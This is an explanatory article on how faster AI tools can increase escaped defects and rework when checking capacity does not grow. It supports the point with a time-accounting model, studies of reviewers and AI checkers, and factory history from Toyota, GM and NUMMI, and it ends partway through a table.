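# Speed amplification in automated work: how faster tools can increase defects and rework

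## How faster work can create more rework

When a tool speeds up production but not checking, more faults can get through and people can spend more time repairing them. "Speed amplification" is a descriptive label for this problem, not an established technical term. Researchers and commentators write about parts of it under other names, such as "verification debt" (checking that someone has put off) and "workslop" (work that looks finished but is not). The problem is older than AI, and some factories dealt with it by letting workers stop the line when they saw a fault. AI tools have revived it because they produce code, reports and analyses in minutes, often for people who could not have done the work themselves. The repairs do not always cancel out the time saved, and in some settings the net gain is large.

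### A billing script

In an invented example, the office manager of a music school sends invoices to 300 families every month. Doing this by hand takes two days, and about three invoices come out wrong. The manager cannot program, but describes the job to an AI tool and ten minutes later has a script that reads the lesson calendar and produces all 300 invoices. The manager adds up the lines on ten of them, finds the totals correct and sends all 300. A month later, a father asks why he paid for a lesson his daughter never had. When a lesson moves to another day, the calendar keeps the old entry with a note beside it, and the script charged eighteen families for both the old entry and the new one.

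Throughput is the number of items finished in a given time, whatever their quality. The music school's throughput went from 300 invoices in two days to 300 in a few minutes. A defect is a fault that makes a piece of work wrong, unsafe or harder to use or change. ISTQB's *Standard glossary of terms used in Software Testing* defines a defect more narrowly, as a failure to meet requirements or specifications. The wider definition is useful in the music school's case because nobody ever wrote down that a moved lesson costs nothing extra, so on a strict reading the script met its specification.

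The defect rate is the share of items with a defect. Here, 18 of 300 invoices have one, a rate of 6%, compared with 1% for manual work. The rate depends on whether we count invoices or scripts. Counting scripts gives one item with one defect. A single fault in a tool can spread to everything the tool produces.

The detection rate is the share of defective items that a check catches. Here it was zero, because the check caught none of the eighteen faulty invoices. Bad luck played some part, since a random sample of ten invoices would miss all the faulty ones slightly more than half the time. But better luck would not have helped much, because adding up the lines cannot reveal a line that should not be there. Someone has to compare the invoice with the calendar to find that. All eighteen were escaped defects, meaning defects that pass every check and reach the next user of the work. Rework is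 the time spent correcting, redoing or withdrawing work that was treated as finished. Here that meant finding the cause, tracing the other seventeen families, refunding them and sending new invoices. Total time depends on production, checking and repair together, and the rework may still take less than the two days saved.

Checking capacity is the amount of work that the available people and tools can examine properly in a given time. The manager might compare forty invoices with the calendar in an afternoon, but cannot check the script itself. The AI tool changed neither of these capacities. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI-written software, compares this to a factory that buys more machines for the start of the line but adds no inspection or shipping capacity, so the queue moves to those later stages. A manager also cannot plan for the checking by counting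 pages. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that in research work, a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be quick to assess.

In office work, AI tools can shift effort from writing to reviewing. Tate and Yang, two information-management academics in New Zealand, write in their comment piece *Like drinking from a firehose* that someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which a subject expert then needs hours to correct. They estimate that the reviewer's share of the effort has risen from about 20% to more than 80%. These figures are impressions from a panel discussion and from organisations they spoke to, and nobody timed the work.

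A real case resembles the music school example. In *Artifical Debt*, the programmer brendt_gd (2026) describes a call from a cousin who had used AI to build a web application for a basketball club. A year later, it stopped working two days before an important game. The cousin did not know how to repair it, and further prompts did not help. That failure was at least obvious, whereas the music school's script kept running, and its fault would have remained for another month if the father had been less attentive.

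### How software reaches its users

Much of the evidence comes from software, because programmers' tools keep a dated record of each step. A programmer works on a separate copy of the code and saves each change as a commit. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those commits into the shared code. Automated tests run, and colleagues review the change, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, lists catching bugs before they reach the main code as one purpose of this stage. After the merge, the team packages the code as a release and delivers it to users. If a change causes trouble, the team can revert it, which on GitHub means opening a new pull request that undoes the old one. Reverts are easy to count, but the count misses many defects because a team can also repair a fault with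 a new commit, and a defect that nobody notices leaves no record. The billing script had no tests and no second reader, and releasing it took only pressing "send".

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that AI tools "cause more bugs" may mean that more output brings more defects, that a larger share of the output is defective, that checks catch a smaller share of the defects, or that each defect takes more work to repair. Any of these can be true without the others.

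Higher output alone can increase rework. If the music school starts billing for four other schools of the same size, and 1% of invoices are still wrong, the number of wrong invoices rises from three to fifteen. The error rate is unchanged, but whoever handles complaints has five times the work. Showing that this has happened requires counts of both defects and items from before and after the tool was introduced. Without output figures, a rise in bugs, reverts or incidents is as consistent with higher output as with lower quality.

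Showing that a tool raises the defect rate requires comparing the share of defective items in similar work done with and without it, under equally close inspection. Similar work is hard to find in ordinary records because people choose which jobs to give the tool, and the best way to solve this problem is to assign jobs at random. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and found that 99.1% had at some time accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That figure alone is weak evidence that AI raises the defect rate, because presumably nearly all of these developers had also written subtle bugs by hand.

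Software teams often track the change fail rate, a measure used by DORA, a long-running research programme on how software teams perform. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, defines it as the share of deployments (changes put into live use) that need immediate intervention. Because it is a ratio, more output does not inflate it. But it includes only failures that someone noticed and thought urgent, so better testing before release would lower it even if programmers made as many mistakes as before. It would not have included the music school's invoices. DORA added a deployment rework rate in 2024 because, as Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, the change fail rate had been used as a proxy for the amount of rework. The newer measure is the share of deployments that are unplanned bug fixes, so a one-line correction counts as much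 as a week of repairs.

Harvey reports that in DORA's results, speed and stability go together in most teams, and the best performers do well on both. These results also count against the simple view that speed ruins quality. But this is a correlation across teams, and a team may be fast because its tests are good. It doesn't show what happens when a team gets a faster way of writing code and keeps its old tests.

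The detection rate is harder to measure than the defect rate because the total number of defects includes those nobody has found. ISTQB offers a practical substitute called the defect detection percentage, which is the number of defects found at one stage of testing divided by the number found at that stage and by any means afterwards. If reviewers find 30 defects and users later report 10, the figure is 75%. This figure is too high whenever users miss defects or do not report them. A sounder method is fault seeding, which ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing Release Notes* (2021) describes as adding defects on purpose to monitor how many of them a check finds.

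In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether 36 people would catch defects in the work of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and carries out programming tasks with little step-by-step direction. Each participant had six small tasks. In two of them, the agent delivered code with a planted defect that the visible checks did not catch, and the instructions had warned everyone that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on a billing function that had to treat approved, refunded and cancelled charges differently. Detection rates therefore depend on the check, the person and the kind of fault, and one overall figure hides a lot of this variation. People's confidence that they have checked properly can't replace measuring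 how many defects they catch. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, participants rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The experiment cannot show that AI lowered the detection rate, because no participant checked code from a human colleague. To test this, researchers would have to plant the same defects in AI and human code, or give the same reviewers a normal load and then a doubled one.

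To show that each defect takes more effort to repair, researchers would need to compare the hours spent on similar defects, grouped by when people found them or how the work was produced. Many programmers assume that late repairs take more effort. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) repeats this belief in discussing students who committed AI-written code without checking it, but supports it only with the students' own accounts. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues resolved in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort. It also traced nearly every citation for the belief to a 1981 book on software economics and its related works. Some dramatic ratios, such as 137 to 1, came from workshop participants who supplied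 no raw data.

That result deserves weight, but it has two limitations. All 171 projects used the same closely monitored development method, which was promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. The researchers argue that the method alone is unlikely to have eliminated the effect. The projects also predate AI coding tools, so they don't show whether a defect takes longer to repair when nobody on the team wrote the code. The music school's script may take five minutes to correct no matter when the error is found, but the number of families to refund grows with delay.

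### What "lacking expertise" can mean

The danger is supposed to be greatest when the user cannot see what is wrong, but people fail to see faults for different reasons.

The office manager doesn't know programming but knows the school's billing rules better than anyone. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats expertise as relative to the task. It cites an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved work outside the user's own occupation, so the situation is not rare. People in this situation tend to judge the output by whether it runs. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of informal writing about programming by prompt, calls this habit "run-and-see validation". Extra effort does not make up for the missing knowledge. One designer in the study by Ma and colleagues, working on a data-science task, said of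 the agent's output that they "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". The designer's analysis scored 38% for validity. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of the planted defects, and even advanced programmers fixed only 57.1%, though the groups had just six and seven members.

Another person may know the field but not the particular case. A professional programmer asked to review the billing script could read every line and approve it, because the code doesn't show what the music school means by a note in its calendar. An experienced engineer reviewing an unfamiliar codebase at a large company has the same problem. Latif and colleagues observed 14 developers building an application with AI and asked them partway through to explain, fix or change a part of it. Understanding was associated with having written the code or with conventions the whole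 team shared, but not with seniority. In their survey, about half of those with eight or more years of programming said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly, compared with roughly one in ten of the rest. Experience evidently brings mainly more careful reading, which is separate from knowledge of the particular system.

Some people know enough but have no time to use what they know. Tate and Yang describe expert reviewers who sometimes have to "let it go" because they cannot keep up with what arrives. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one student said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals thirty minutes to build a model predicting which employees will leave a company, a task that job applicants once had several days to do. One expert handed everything to several agents and ran out of time before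 looking at the result.

It is often hard to tell from the finished work which kind of expertise was missing. The data in that task did not record who had left, so the agent tended to construct that record from the same columns it then used for prediction, which made the accuracy score nearly perfect but meaningless. Of the 15 participants who got as far as a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed. Four of the 11 counted as experts, but the session lasted only thirty minutes, so it is unclear whether they would have caught the flaw with more time.

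## The arithmetic of producing, checking and repairing

A faster tool saves time overall only if it takes more minutes out of production than it adds to checking and repair. For one item, the expected total time is:

T = m + v + p[d·c + (1 − d)·k]

Here m is the time spent making an item, v is the time spent checking it, p is the defect rate and d is the detection rate. A caught defect takes c minutes to repair and an escaped one takes k. The part in brackets is the average repair time for a defective item, and multiplying it by p gives the average repair time over all items. Most items have no defect and take only m + v, while a few take much longer than T.

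The value of k includes the work of correcting the item and all the other work that follows from an escape, such as refunding the music school's families.

The formula assumes that each item has at most one defect and that every repair succeeds. It counts everyone's minutes equally and ignores both false alarms, where a checker sends back sound work, and the time work spends waiting in a queue. It also uses a single average for k, although some repairs take far more effort than others. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, estimate that about 20% of defects cause about 80% of avoidable rework, so a k based on a handful of ordinary defects will probably be too low. Some harm, such as an injury, cannot sensibly be measured in minutes.

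OpenAI researchers have used a shorter version of this sum. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on real tasks from 44 occupations and estimated how much time an expert would save by reviewing the model's work and redoing it when it was unsatisfactory. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives the figures. An average task took an expert 404 minutes and GPT-5 about 4.5, and reviewing the model's work took 109. Graders preferred the model's work to the expert's 39% of the time, so the calculation assumes the expert redoes the other 61%. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement said "roughly 100x faster", which counts only the model's own time.

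GPT-5 is now an old model, but Lijo points out that even a perfect, instant model would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast if reviewing each task still took 109 minutes. The real gain could be smaller, because the calculation assumes perfect review and so leaves out k.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an expert and a novice each write the same kind of report, first by hand and then with an AI tool. A defect takes 20 minutes to repair if it is caught during checking (c) and 600 minutes if it is missed (k).

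| | Making (m) | Checking (v) | Defect rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Making and checking | Total (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert by hand | 60 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 70 | 77.8 |
| Expert with tool | 15 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 35 | 50.6 |
| Novice by hand | 90 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 162 |
| Novice with tool | 15 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 | 213.6 |

Working by hand, the expert spends 70 minutes making and checking a report. One report in ten is defective. Nine in ten of the defective reports take 20 minutes to repair and the rest take 600, an average of 78 minutes, so repair adds 7.8 minutes per report and brings the total to 77.8. The tool doubles both the expert's defect rate and the checking time, but still cuts the total by about a third.

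The novice sees 100 minutes fall to 20, but the total rises from 162 to 213.6 because 32 reports in every 100 now contain an escaped defect, up from 10. This loss comes from the combination of a higher defect rate and a lower detection rate. If the tool doubled the novice's defect rate but the novice still caught half of the defects, the total would be 144 minutes. If detection fell to 0.2 but the defect rate stayed at 0.2, the total would be about 117 minutes. Both totals are lower than the 162 minutes needed when working by hand.

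The result also depends on k, the number of minutes it takes to deal with an escaped defect. The novice's total is 102 + 0.1k minutes by hand and 21.6 + 0.32k minutes with the tool. These are equal when k is about 365 minutes, or six hours. Below that, the tool saves time even for the novice. The expert breaks even at 3,320 minutes, or about 55 hours. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and recommends that studies of time savings report it. It equals the time saved per item divided by the extra escaped defects per item. Readers who know roughly how long an escaped defect takes to deal with in their own work can then judge whether the tool would save them time.

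Changing the invented inputs can weaken or reverse these results. The expert's detection rate of 0.9 is high, since Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews of software catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. At 0.6, the tool would save the expert about 10 minutes per report instead of 27. The novice's defect rate by hand may be too low. Boehm and Basili, writing long before AI coding tools, estimated that 40 to 50% of programs written by ordinary users contain nontrivial defects. If the novice's defect rate by hand were 0.4, the manual total would be 224 minutes, slightly more than the total with the tool. Showing that a tool slows a novice down therefore also requires measuring the novice's defect rate without it.

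A novice may have good reason to prefer the tool even when it increases the total time spent by everyone, because other people may do most of the repairs. If the novice does only 60 of the 600 minutes of work that follow an escape, the tool cuts the novice's own time from 108 minutes to 41 but raises the total by 52. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. A worker chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result, and redoes the task after finding an error. In the model, AI can make a worker less valuable to an employer even if the worker acts rationally and knows how reliable the AI is, because the worker's choices have different consequences for each of them. Workers who are good at checking can become more valuable. A very small difference in checking ability can also determine whether a worker verifies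 the output or accepts it unseen. These theoretical results show that rational workers can delegate too much to AI, but not how common this is.

### How speed lowers detection

In the example, a novice who spends a 400-minute day on reports can make and check 4 by hand or 20 with the tool. With the tool, escaped defects rise from 0.4 to 6.4 a day, and repairing one day's escaped defects takes 64 hours. The example uses a fixed detection rate for each person and way of working, but detection also depends on how long someone looks. If the novice has to check 20 reports in the time previously spent checking 4, the detection rate also falls.

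*Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (1993), a research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the trade-off between speed and accuracy in aircraft inspection, drawing on work by C. G. Drury and others. An inspector searching for cracks looks at one point after another, for a quarter to half a second each, and can detect a defect only in a small area around each point. Searching for longer raises the chance of finding a defect, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search* (Drury and Forsman, 1996) describes visual search as the major resource-limited task in inspection.

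A simple model of such a search is:

d = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Here t is the time spent searching an item and τ (tau) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. Lijo traces the equation to B. O. Koopman's 1946 work on search for the US Navy. The equation follows if the searcher looks at random and has the same chance of finding the defect at every moment. Suppose each glance has a 1% chance of landing on the defect. The chance of missing it in all of the first 100 glances is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. After 200 glances it is about 13%.

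Suppose a team has just enough time to spend 2τ checking each item, and catches 86% of the defects. If the number of items doubles and the total checking time stays the same, each item gets τ and the team catches only 63%. At a defect rate of 10%, the team used to miss about 1.4 of the 10 defects in 100 items, and now misses about 7.4 of the 20 in 200 items. Escaped defects have increased by a factor of about 5.4, although output has only doubled and the defect rate has not changed.

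The team would have to double its total checking time to keep catching 86% of the defects. Keeping the number of escaped defects unchanged would take about 2.7 times the original checking time, because the team would have to halve the share of defects it misses while checking twice as many items.

Random search is a pessimistic assumption. According to the FAA report, systematic search is always more efficient, and researchers believe that people fall somewhere between the two. But even a perfectly systematic inspector would lose accuracy if the number of items doubled, unless the inspector had time to spare. An inspector who had just enough time to cover each item once would now be able to examine only half of each item.

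Lijo tested the shape of the curve on an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs. Each brief had one planted wrong figure, and the reviewer could look up only a limited number of lines in the original company filings. It corrected none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The equation fitted these results somewhat better than a straight line, so the first lookups helped the most. A random search never reaches 100%, but this one did because there were only nine lines to check. The test used 25 faulty briefs at each level and one AI model, so it is weak evidence about people.

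The model also covers only defects that the checker would recognise on seeing them. For a checker who lacks the knowledge to recognise a defect, τ is so long that extra time makes almost no difference. Even a trained inspector who finds a suspicious mark must then decide whether it is a defect, which the FAA report treats as a separate task with its own errors.

### How much checking is worthwhile

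The search model also implies that checking is worth continuing as long as another minute of it saves more than a minute of expected repair. In Lijo's example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair if caught and 600 if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the defect rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. At a defect rate of 10%, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per item, and at 1% it is less than a minute.

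Someone who always checks for the best length of time lets through defects in about 0.85% of items, whether the tool gets 2% or 20% of its drafts wrong. A more accurate tool reduces checking time, but it doesn't reduce the share of finished items with defects until the tool's own defect rate falls below 0.85%. The exact result depends on the search equation and on the checker knowing the tool's defect rate.

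People who overestimate a tool check too little. In Lijo's example, suppose a tool gets more than about 8.5% of its drafts wrong and a user believes it is ten times as reliable as it is. The user spends about 12 minutes less on each item, but the total time rises by 33.5 minutes because more defects escape. Underestimating the tool by the same factor wastes less time, about 7 minutes.

Lijo also gave the AI reviewer false information about how reliable the briefs were. When told the true defect rate of 30%, the reviewer checked thoroughly and let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes of work and an escaped error as 600. By that count, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later work. An AI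 reviewer that follows the time values in its instructions may behave quite differently from a person, but the test isolates the effect of a false belief about reliability.

Human inspectors also seem to stop early. According to the FAA report, aircraft inspectors usually scan each area only once, despite having strong reasons to be accurate, apparently because they recognise that a second scan would find less. Whether one scan is enough depends on how much they miss, and the report recommends regular retraining or test sessions so that inspectors do not work too fast for the accuracy required.

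### When speed does little harm

Speed is mostly harmless when escaped defects take little time to fix. If k in the worked example were 60 minutes instead of 600, the tool would cut the novice's total from 108 minutes to 41, even though the novice would still miss four defects in five. Rough drafts and throwaway prototypes may fit this case. k is also lower when mistakes are easy to reverse, provided someone notices them before they do lasting damage. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a program in minutes, but that does not undo an invoice that a family has already paid.

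A quick and reliable check has a similar effect. Suppose the novice had an automatic test that took one minute and caught 95% of the defects. With k again at 600 and the tool's defect rate still at 0.4, the total would be about 36 minutes, which is less than the expert needs with the tool. Such a test is hard to get, because whoever writes it has to know what correct work looks like.

A tool may also be reliable enough to use without checking, but showing this takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that a user would have to examine 352 drafts and find no defects to be 95% confident that the tool's defect rate is below 0.85%. The drafts also have to come from the same kind of work, because a good record on one task is little evidence of reliability on another.

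### Do late repairs really cost more?

In the worked example, an escaped defect takes 30 times as long to deal with as a caught one. Many software engineers would find that ratio modest. In 1976 the computer scientist Barry Boehm reported that the cost of fixing a defect rises steeply as a project progresses, and in his 1981 book he plotted this increase using data on large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that put the cost of correcting a requirements defect after delivery at 50 to 200 times the cost of correcting it early. Requirements describe what the software should do, and a mistake in one sentence can affect hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and user manuals.

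Boehm later qualified the claim. He and Basili say that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They also say that good design can lower the ratio for large systems by confining most fixes to small, separate parts of the code.

The study of 171 projects by Menzies and colleagues found much smaller increases. Coding mistakes took a median of 10 minutes to fix in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing, the last stage before delivery. Requirements defects took 13 minutes in the first review and 24 in system testing. The only statistically significant increase was for defects from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix in requirements review and 24 in unit testing, when programmers test small parts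 of the code separately. Harder defects did not follow Boehm's curve either. At the 90th percentile, the repair time for requirements defects only tripled, from 42 minutes to 126.

This is good evidence against a steep rise during development, but it does not measure k, because Menzies and colleagues had no data from after delivery, when escaped defects reach users. They reply that earlier studies had also reported large increases before delivery, which should have appeared in their own data. That is a fair answer to the claim that the curve is a general law, but it doesn't settle what happens once customers have relied on faulty software. The study also did not separate severe defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation.

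The older evidence that Menzies and colleagues collected is mixed. A 1995 report from the telecommunications company Nortel found that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it in system testing. At a NASA space centre, certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. The raw data behind most of these reports are no longer available, so nobody can check whether the projects differed in size, kinds of defects or how they counted costs.

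The length of a project may explain some of the disagreement. PMI's *Cost of Change on Software Teams*, a guide from a professional body for project managers, says that Boehm continued his research into the early 2010s and found the rising cost curve in agile teams, which work in short cycles, as well as in traditional ones. It also says that frequent releases lower the average cost of a change because teams find problems sooner. Half of the projects Menzies and colleagues studied lasted about two months or less, which leaves costs little time to grow even if delay does raise them.

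Delay in finding an error can matter within a single AI task too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checking an AI agent's work at intermediate steps with checking it only at the end, on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%). They saved about 29% when the error came early, because people had less work to diagnose and redo, but slightly slowed the task when the error came late. The time lost by checking only at the end therefore depended on how much later work relied on the mistake. These tasks took only minutes, so the results cannot show how much extra work a defect causes after months of use.

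The table below applies different ratios to the worked example, keeping c at 20 minutes. The ratio of 1.6 comes from the coding defects in the 171 projects, 5 and 100 are Boehm and Basili's figures, and 200 is the top of the range McConnell cites.

| Ratio of k to c | Expert by hand | Expert with tool | Novice by hand | Novice with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 72.1 | 39.2 | 105.2 | 31.8 |
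| 5 | 72.8 | 40.6 | 112 | 53.6 |
| 30 | 77.8 | 50.6 | 162 | 213.6 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 78.6 | 302 | 661.6 |
| 200 | 111.8 | 118.6 | 502 | 1,301.6 |

The novice starts to lose time at a ratio of about 18, and the expert at 166. Based on the evidence from the 171 projects, the tool would save time for both. A ratio of 30 is plausible for a large system, or where an escaped defect creates work outside the code, but the evidence is too limited to assume that ratio for every kind of work.

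## What factories learned about speed and defects

A factory machine with a wrong setting makes the same mistake on every item until someone notices. Suppose a machine drills a hole in 300 metal brackets an hour, and somebody knocks its guide two millimetres out of place. If an inspector measures one bracket every two hours, the machine can make up to 600 faulty brackets before anyone stops it. A machine twice as fast could make 1,200, unless the inspector also measured twice as often. A worker drilling by hand makes mistakes too, but they vary from one bracket to the next, and the worker can see each hole.

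A constant fault is easy to find once someone looks. Every bracket drilled after the knock is wrong, so measuring any one of them reveals the fault. The music school's script was harder to check because it went wrong only for families with a moved lesson.

Stock waiting between two steps delays the discovery of defects. If 500 good brackets are waiting ahead of the first faulty one, the worker who fits them will find the fault only after using all 500. By then the machine has drilled about 500 more. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, call such stocks buffers and argue that they let a car plant ignore or put off its problems.

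### How small error rates add up

Yield is the share of items that come through a process without a defect. If a product goes through 20 steps and each step goes right 99% of the time, the yield is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so about 18 products in every 100 have at least one defect although each step rarely fails. The yield would be 98% if each step went right 99.9% of the time, and 36% at 95%. A car has more than 30,000 parts, according to Toyota. If 99.99% of parts were good and the bad ones turned up at random, about 5% of cars would have no bad parts.

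This calculation assumes that faults at different steps are independent. If the same few products have faults at several steps, perhaps because they started as bent sheets of metal, the yield is higher than 82%.

Checking after every step may let as many defects escape as checking once at the end. Suppose each check catches 80% of defective items and workers repair whatever it catches. About 4 products in 100 leave the factory with a defect, whether they are checked after each of the 20 steps or only after the last. But a final inspector has to look for twenty kinds of fault at once, which makes an 80% catch rate harder to achieve. By then, the factory has also put up to 19 more steps of work into a faulty product, and the machine that caused the fault has kept running.

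### Jidoka: stopping when something is wrong

Jidoka is Toyota's principle that a machine or a worker stops production as soon as something is abnormal. The company loosely translates the word as "automation with a human touch". Applied to the drill, it would have four steps:

1. **Detect.** A gauge measures each hole and finds one outside the permitted limits.
2. **Stop.** The drill switches itself off, so there is one faulty bracket instead of 600.
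3. **Fix.** A worker moves the guide back and scraps the bracket.
4. **Find the cause.** The team discovers that passing trolleys hit the guide, and fits a guard.

Without the last step the drill would keep stopping, and the workers would be tempted to disconnect the gauge.

The idea of a machine that stops itself when something goes wrong comes from weaving. In a loom, a shuttle carries the weft thread back and forth across lengthwise warp threads. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* explains that a power loom that keeps running after a thread breaks produces damaged fabric. In 1897 Toyoda, whose son later founded the car company, completed a power loom that stopped when the weft broke or ran out. A model sold from 1905 also stopped when a warp thread broke.

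AllAboutLean's *Examples of Jidoka* describes how this worked on a later loom, the Model G. Each warp thread held up a small piece of sheet metal, and a bar moved back and forth beneath it in time with the shuttle. When a thread broke, the metal dropped into the bar's path and jammed it, which stopped the loom at once.

The device prevented bad cloth and also let one operator run several looms, because nobody had to watch a loom that stopped by itself. Toyoda had increased checking capacity along with output, and the check took no time while the threads were intact.

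Most faults in a car plant are harder for a machine to detect than a broken thread, so Toyota gave workers a cord to pull when they saw a problem. Pulling it lights up the andon, a board that shows where the problem is, and calls the person in charge. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) describes workers pulling the cord once to summon help and again, if necessary, to stop the whole line.

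A poka-yoke, or mistake-proofing device, makes an error impossible or immediately obvious. In a well-known example from the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo, workers assembling a small switch sometimes forgot one of its two springs. Shingo had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch. If a spring was left in the dish at the end, the worker could see without any extra skill that the switch was incomplete.

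Helper and Henderson report that stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. Suppose, in an invented example, that a fault costs $500 per car to repair and the line makes a car a minute. A three-minute stop then costs $30,000, as much as repairing 60 cars, so it pays only if the fault would otherwise have gone unnoticed for at least an hour. The worker has to decide in seconds, without knowing how long the fault would go unnoticed. Frequent stops are worthwhile mainly because the fourth step prevents the same fault from coming back.

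### General Motors and NUMMI

In the 1980s General Motors (GM) tried to catch up with its Japanese competitors by automating. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that GM spent $6 billion on new technology and automation in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. Helper and Henderson give a total of over $45 billion for 1980 to 1985, including acquisitions.

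*GM's Plants*, a University of Texas at Austin account that draws on press articles from 1987 and 1991, describes the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated vehicles for carrying parts. Robots there smashed cars, sprayed paint in the wrong places and damaged one another. Computers monitored the robots but produced more data than the workers had time to read, so adjustments came too late. The account gives no count of defective cars.

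GM's wider results were poor, though they concern output more than defects. The Tuck case study reports that some of GM's plants ran at half capacity because of faults in their computer systems. In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. The Toyota figure exaggerates the gap because Toyota bought more of its parts from other companies, whose employees are not counted. The case study also cites research by Lieberman and Dhawan of UCLA, who found that GM's plant productivity fell between 1984 and 1991, when the investment should have been paying off.

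In 1984, GM and Toyota opened a joint venture called NUMMI in a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. Fremont had been one of GM's least productive plants, with unexcused absence often above 20%. NUMMI hired most of its workers from the old plant's workforce, along with the entire union leadership, but used Toyota's methods. NUMMI's senior GM manager estimated that it was 10 to 20% less automated than a typical GM small-car plant, though it still used 170 robots to weld car bodies.

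In 1986 John Krafcik, then a researcher at MIT, compared NUMMI with the old Fremont plant, a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. MacDuffie and Pil (2012) describe this comparison as the start of the international assembly-plant study. After adjusting for differences such as car size and the amount of automated welding, Krafcik found that Framingham needed 30.8 hours of labour per car, NUMMI 19.6 and Takaoka 18.0. On a *Consumer Reports* reliability index, where higher is better, NUMMI's cars scored 3.6 to 3.8, compared with 2.6 to 3.0 for cars from the old Fremont plant.

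This is strong evidence that a plant did not need GM's level of automation to make reliable cars quickly. It does not show that robots caused GM's problems or that the andon cord solved Fremont's. NUMMI's first car was a Toyota design already in production, so Toyota had fixed many of its manufacturing problems beforehand. The workers had also been unemployed for two years, and some said fear of another closure kept them working hard.

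NUMMI's record was also uneven. In J.D. Power's survey of new-car owners, its cars had 117 problems per 100 vehicles in 1989, well below the American average of 151. The next year the plant introduced a new model with several new suppliers, and the figure rose to 145, slightly worse than the average of 142. Stopping the line does not help much with faults that workers have not yet learned to recognise. The figure returned to 117 in 1991.

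GM found NUMMI's methods difficult to copy. Helper and Henderson retell a consultant's story about a GM manager whose superior ordered him to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and reproduce it. A photograph can show where a cord hangs, but not whether a worker who pulls it will get help or a reprimand. GM introduced some of NUMMI's practices at its plant in Van Nuys, California, but the plant improved much less, and GM soon closed it.

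### Automation and quality in 62 plants

In the assembly-plant study, MacDuffie and Krafcik went on to compare 62 plants making non-luxury cars. They measured automation as the share of direct production steps in welding, painting and assembly that machines carried out. For quality, they used J.D. Power's 1989 survey or, for cars not sold in the United States, company data adjusted to match it. They counted only defects that an assembly plant can affect, such as badly fitting panels, poor paint and loose electrical connections.

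They also scored each plant's organisation. "Lean" plants had small buffers, trained workers broadly and made production workers responsible for inspection. "Mass production" plants had large buffers, narrow jobs and specialist inspectors. Dividing the plants at the average for both measures gave these results:

| Automation | Organisation | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
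| High | Lean | 22 | 49 |
| Low | Lean | 35 | 73 |
| High | Mass production | 30 | 79 |
| Low | Mass production | 41 | 104 |

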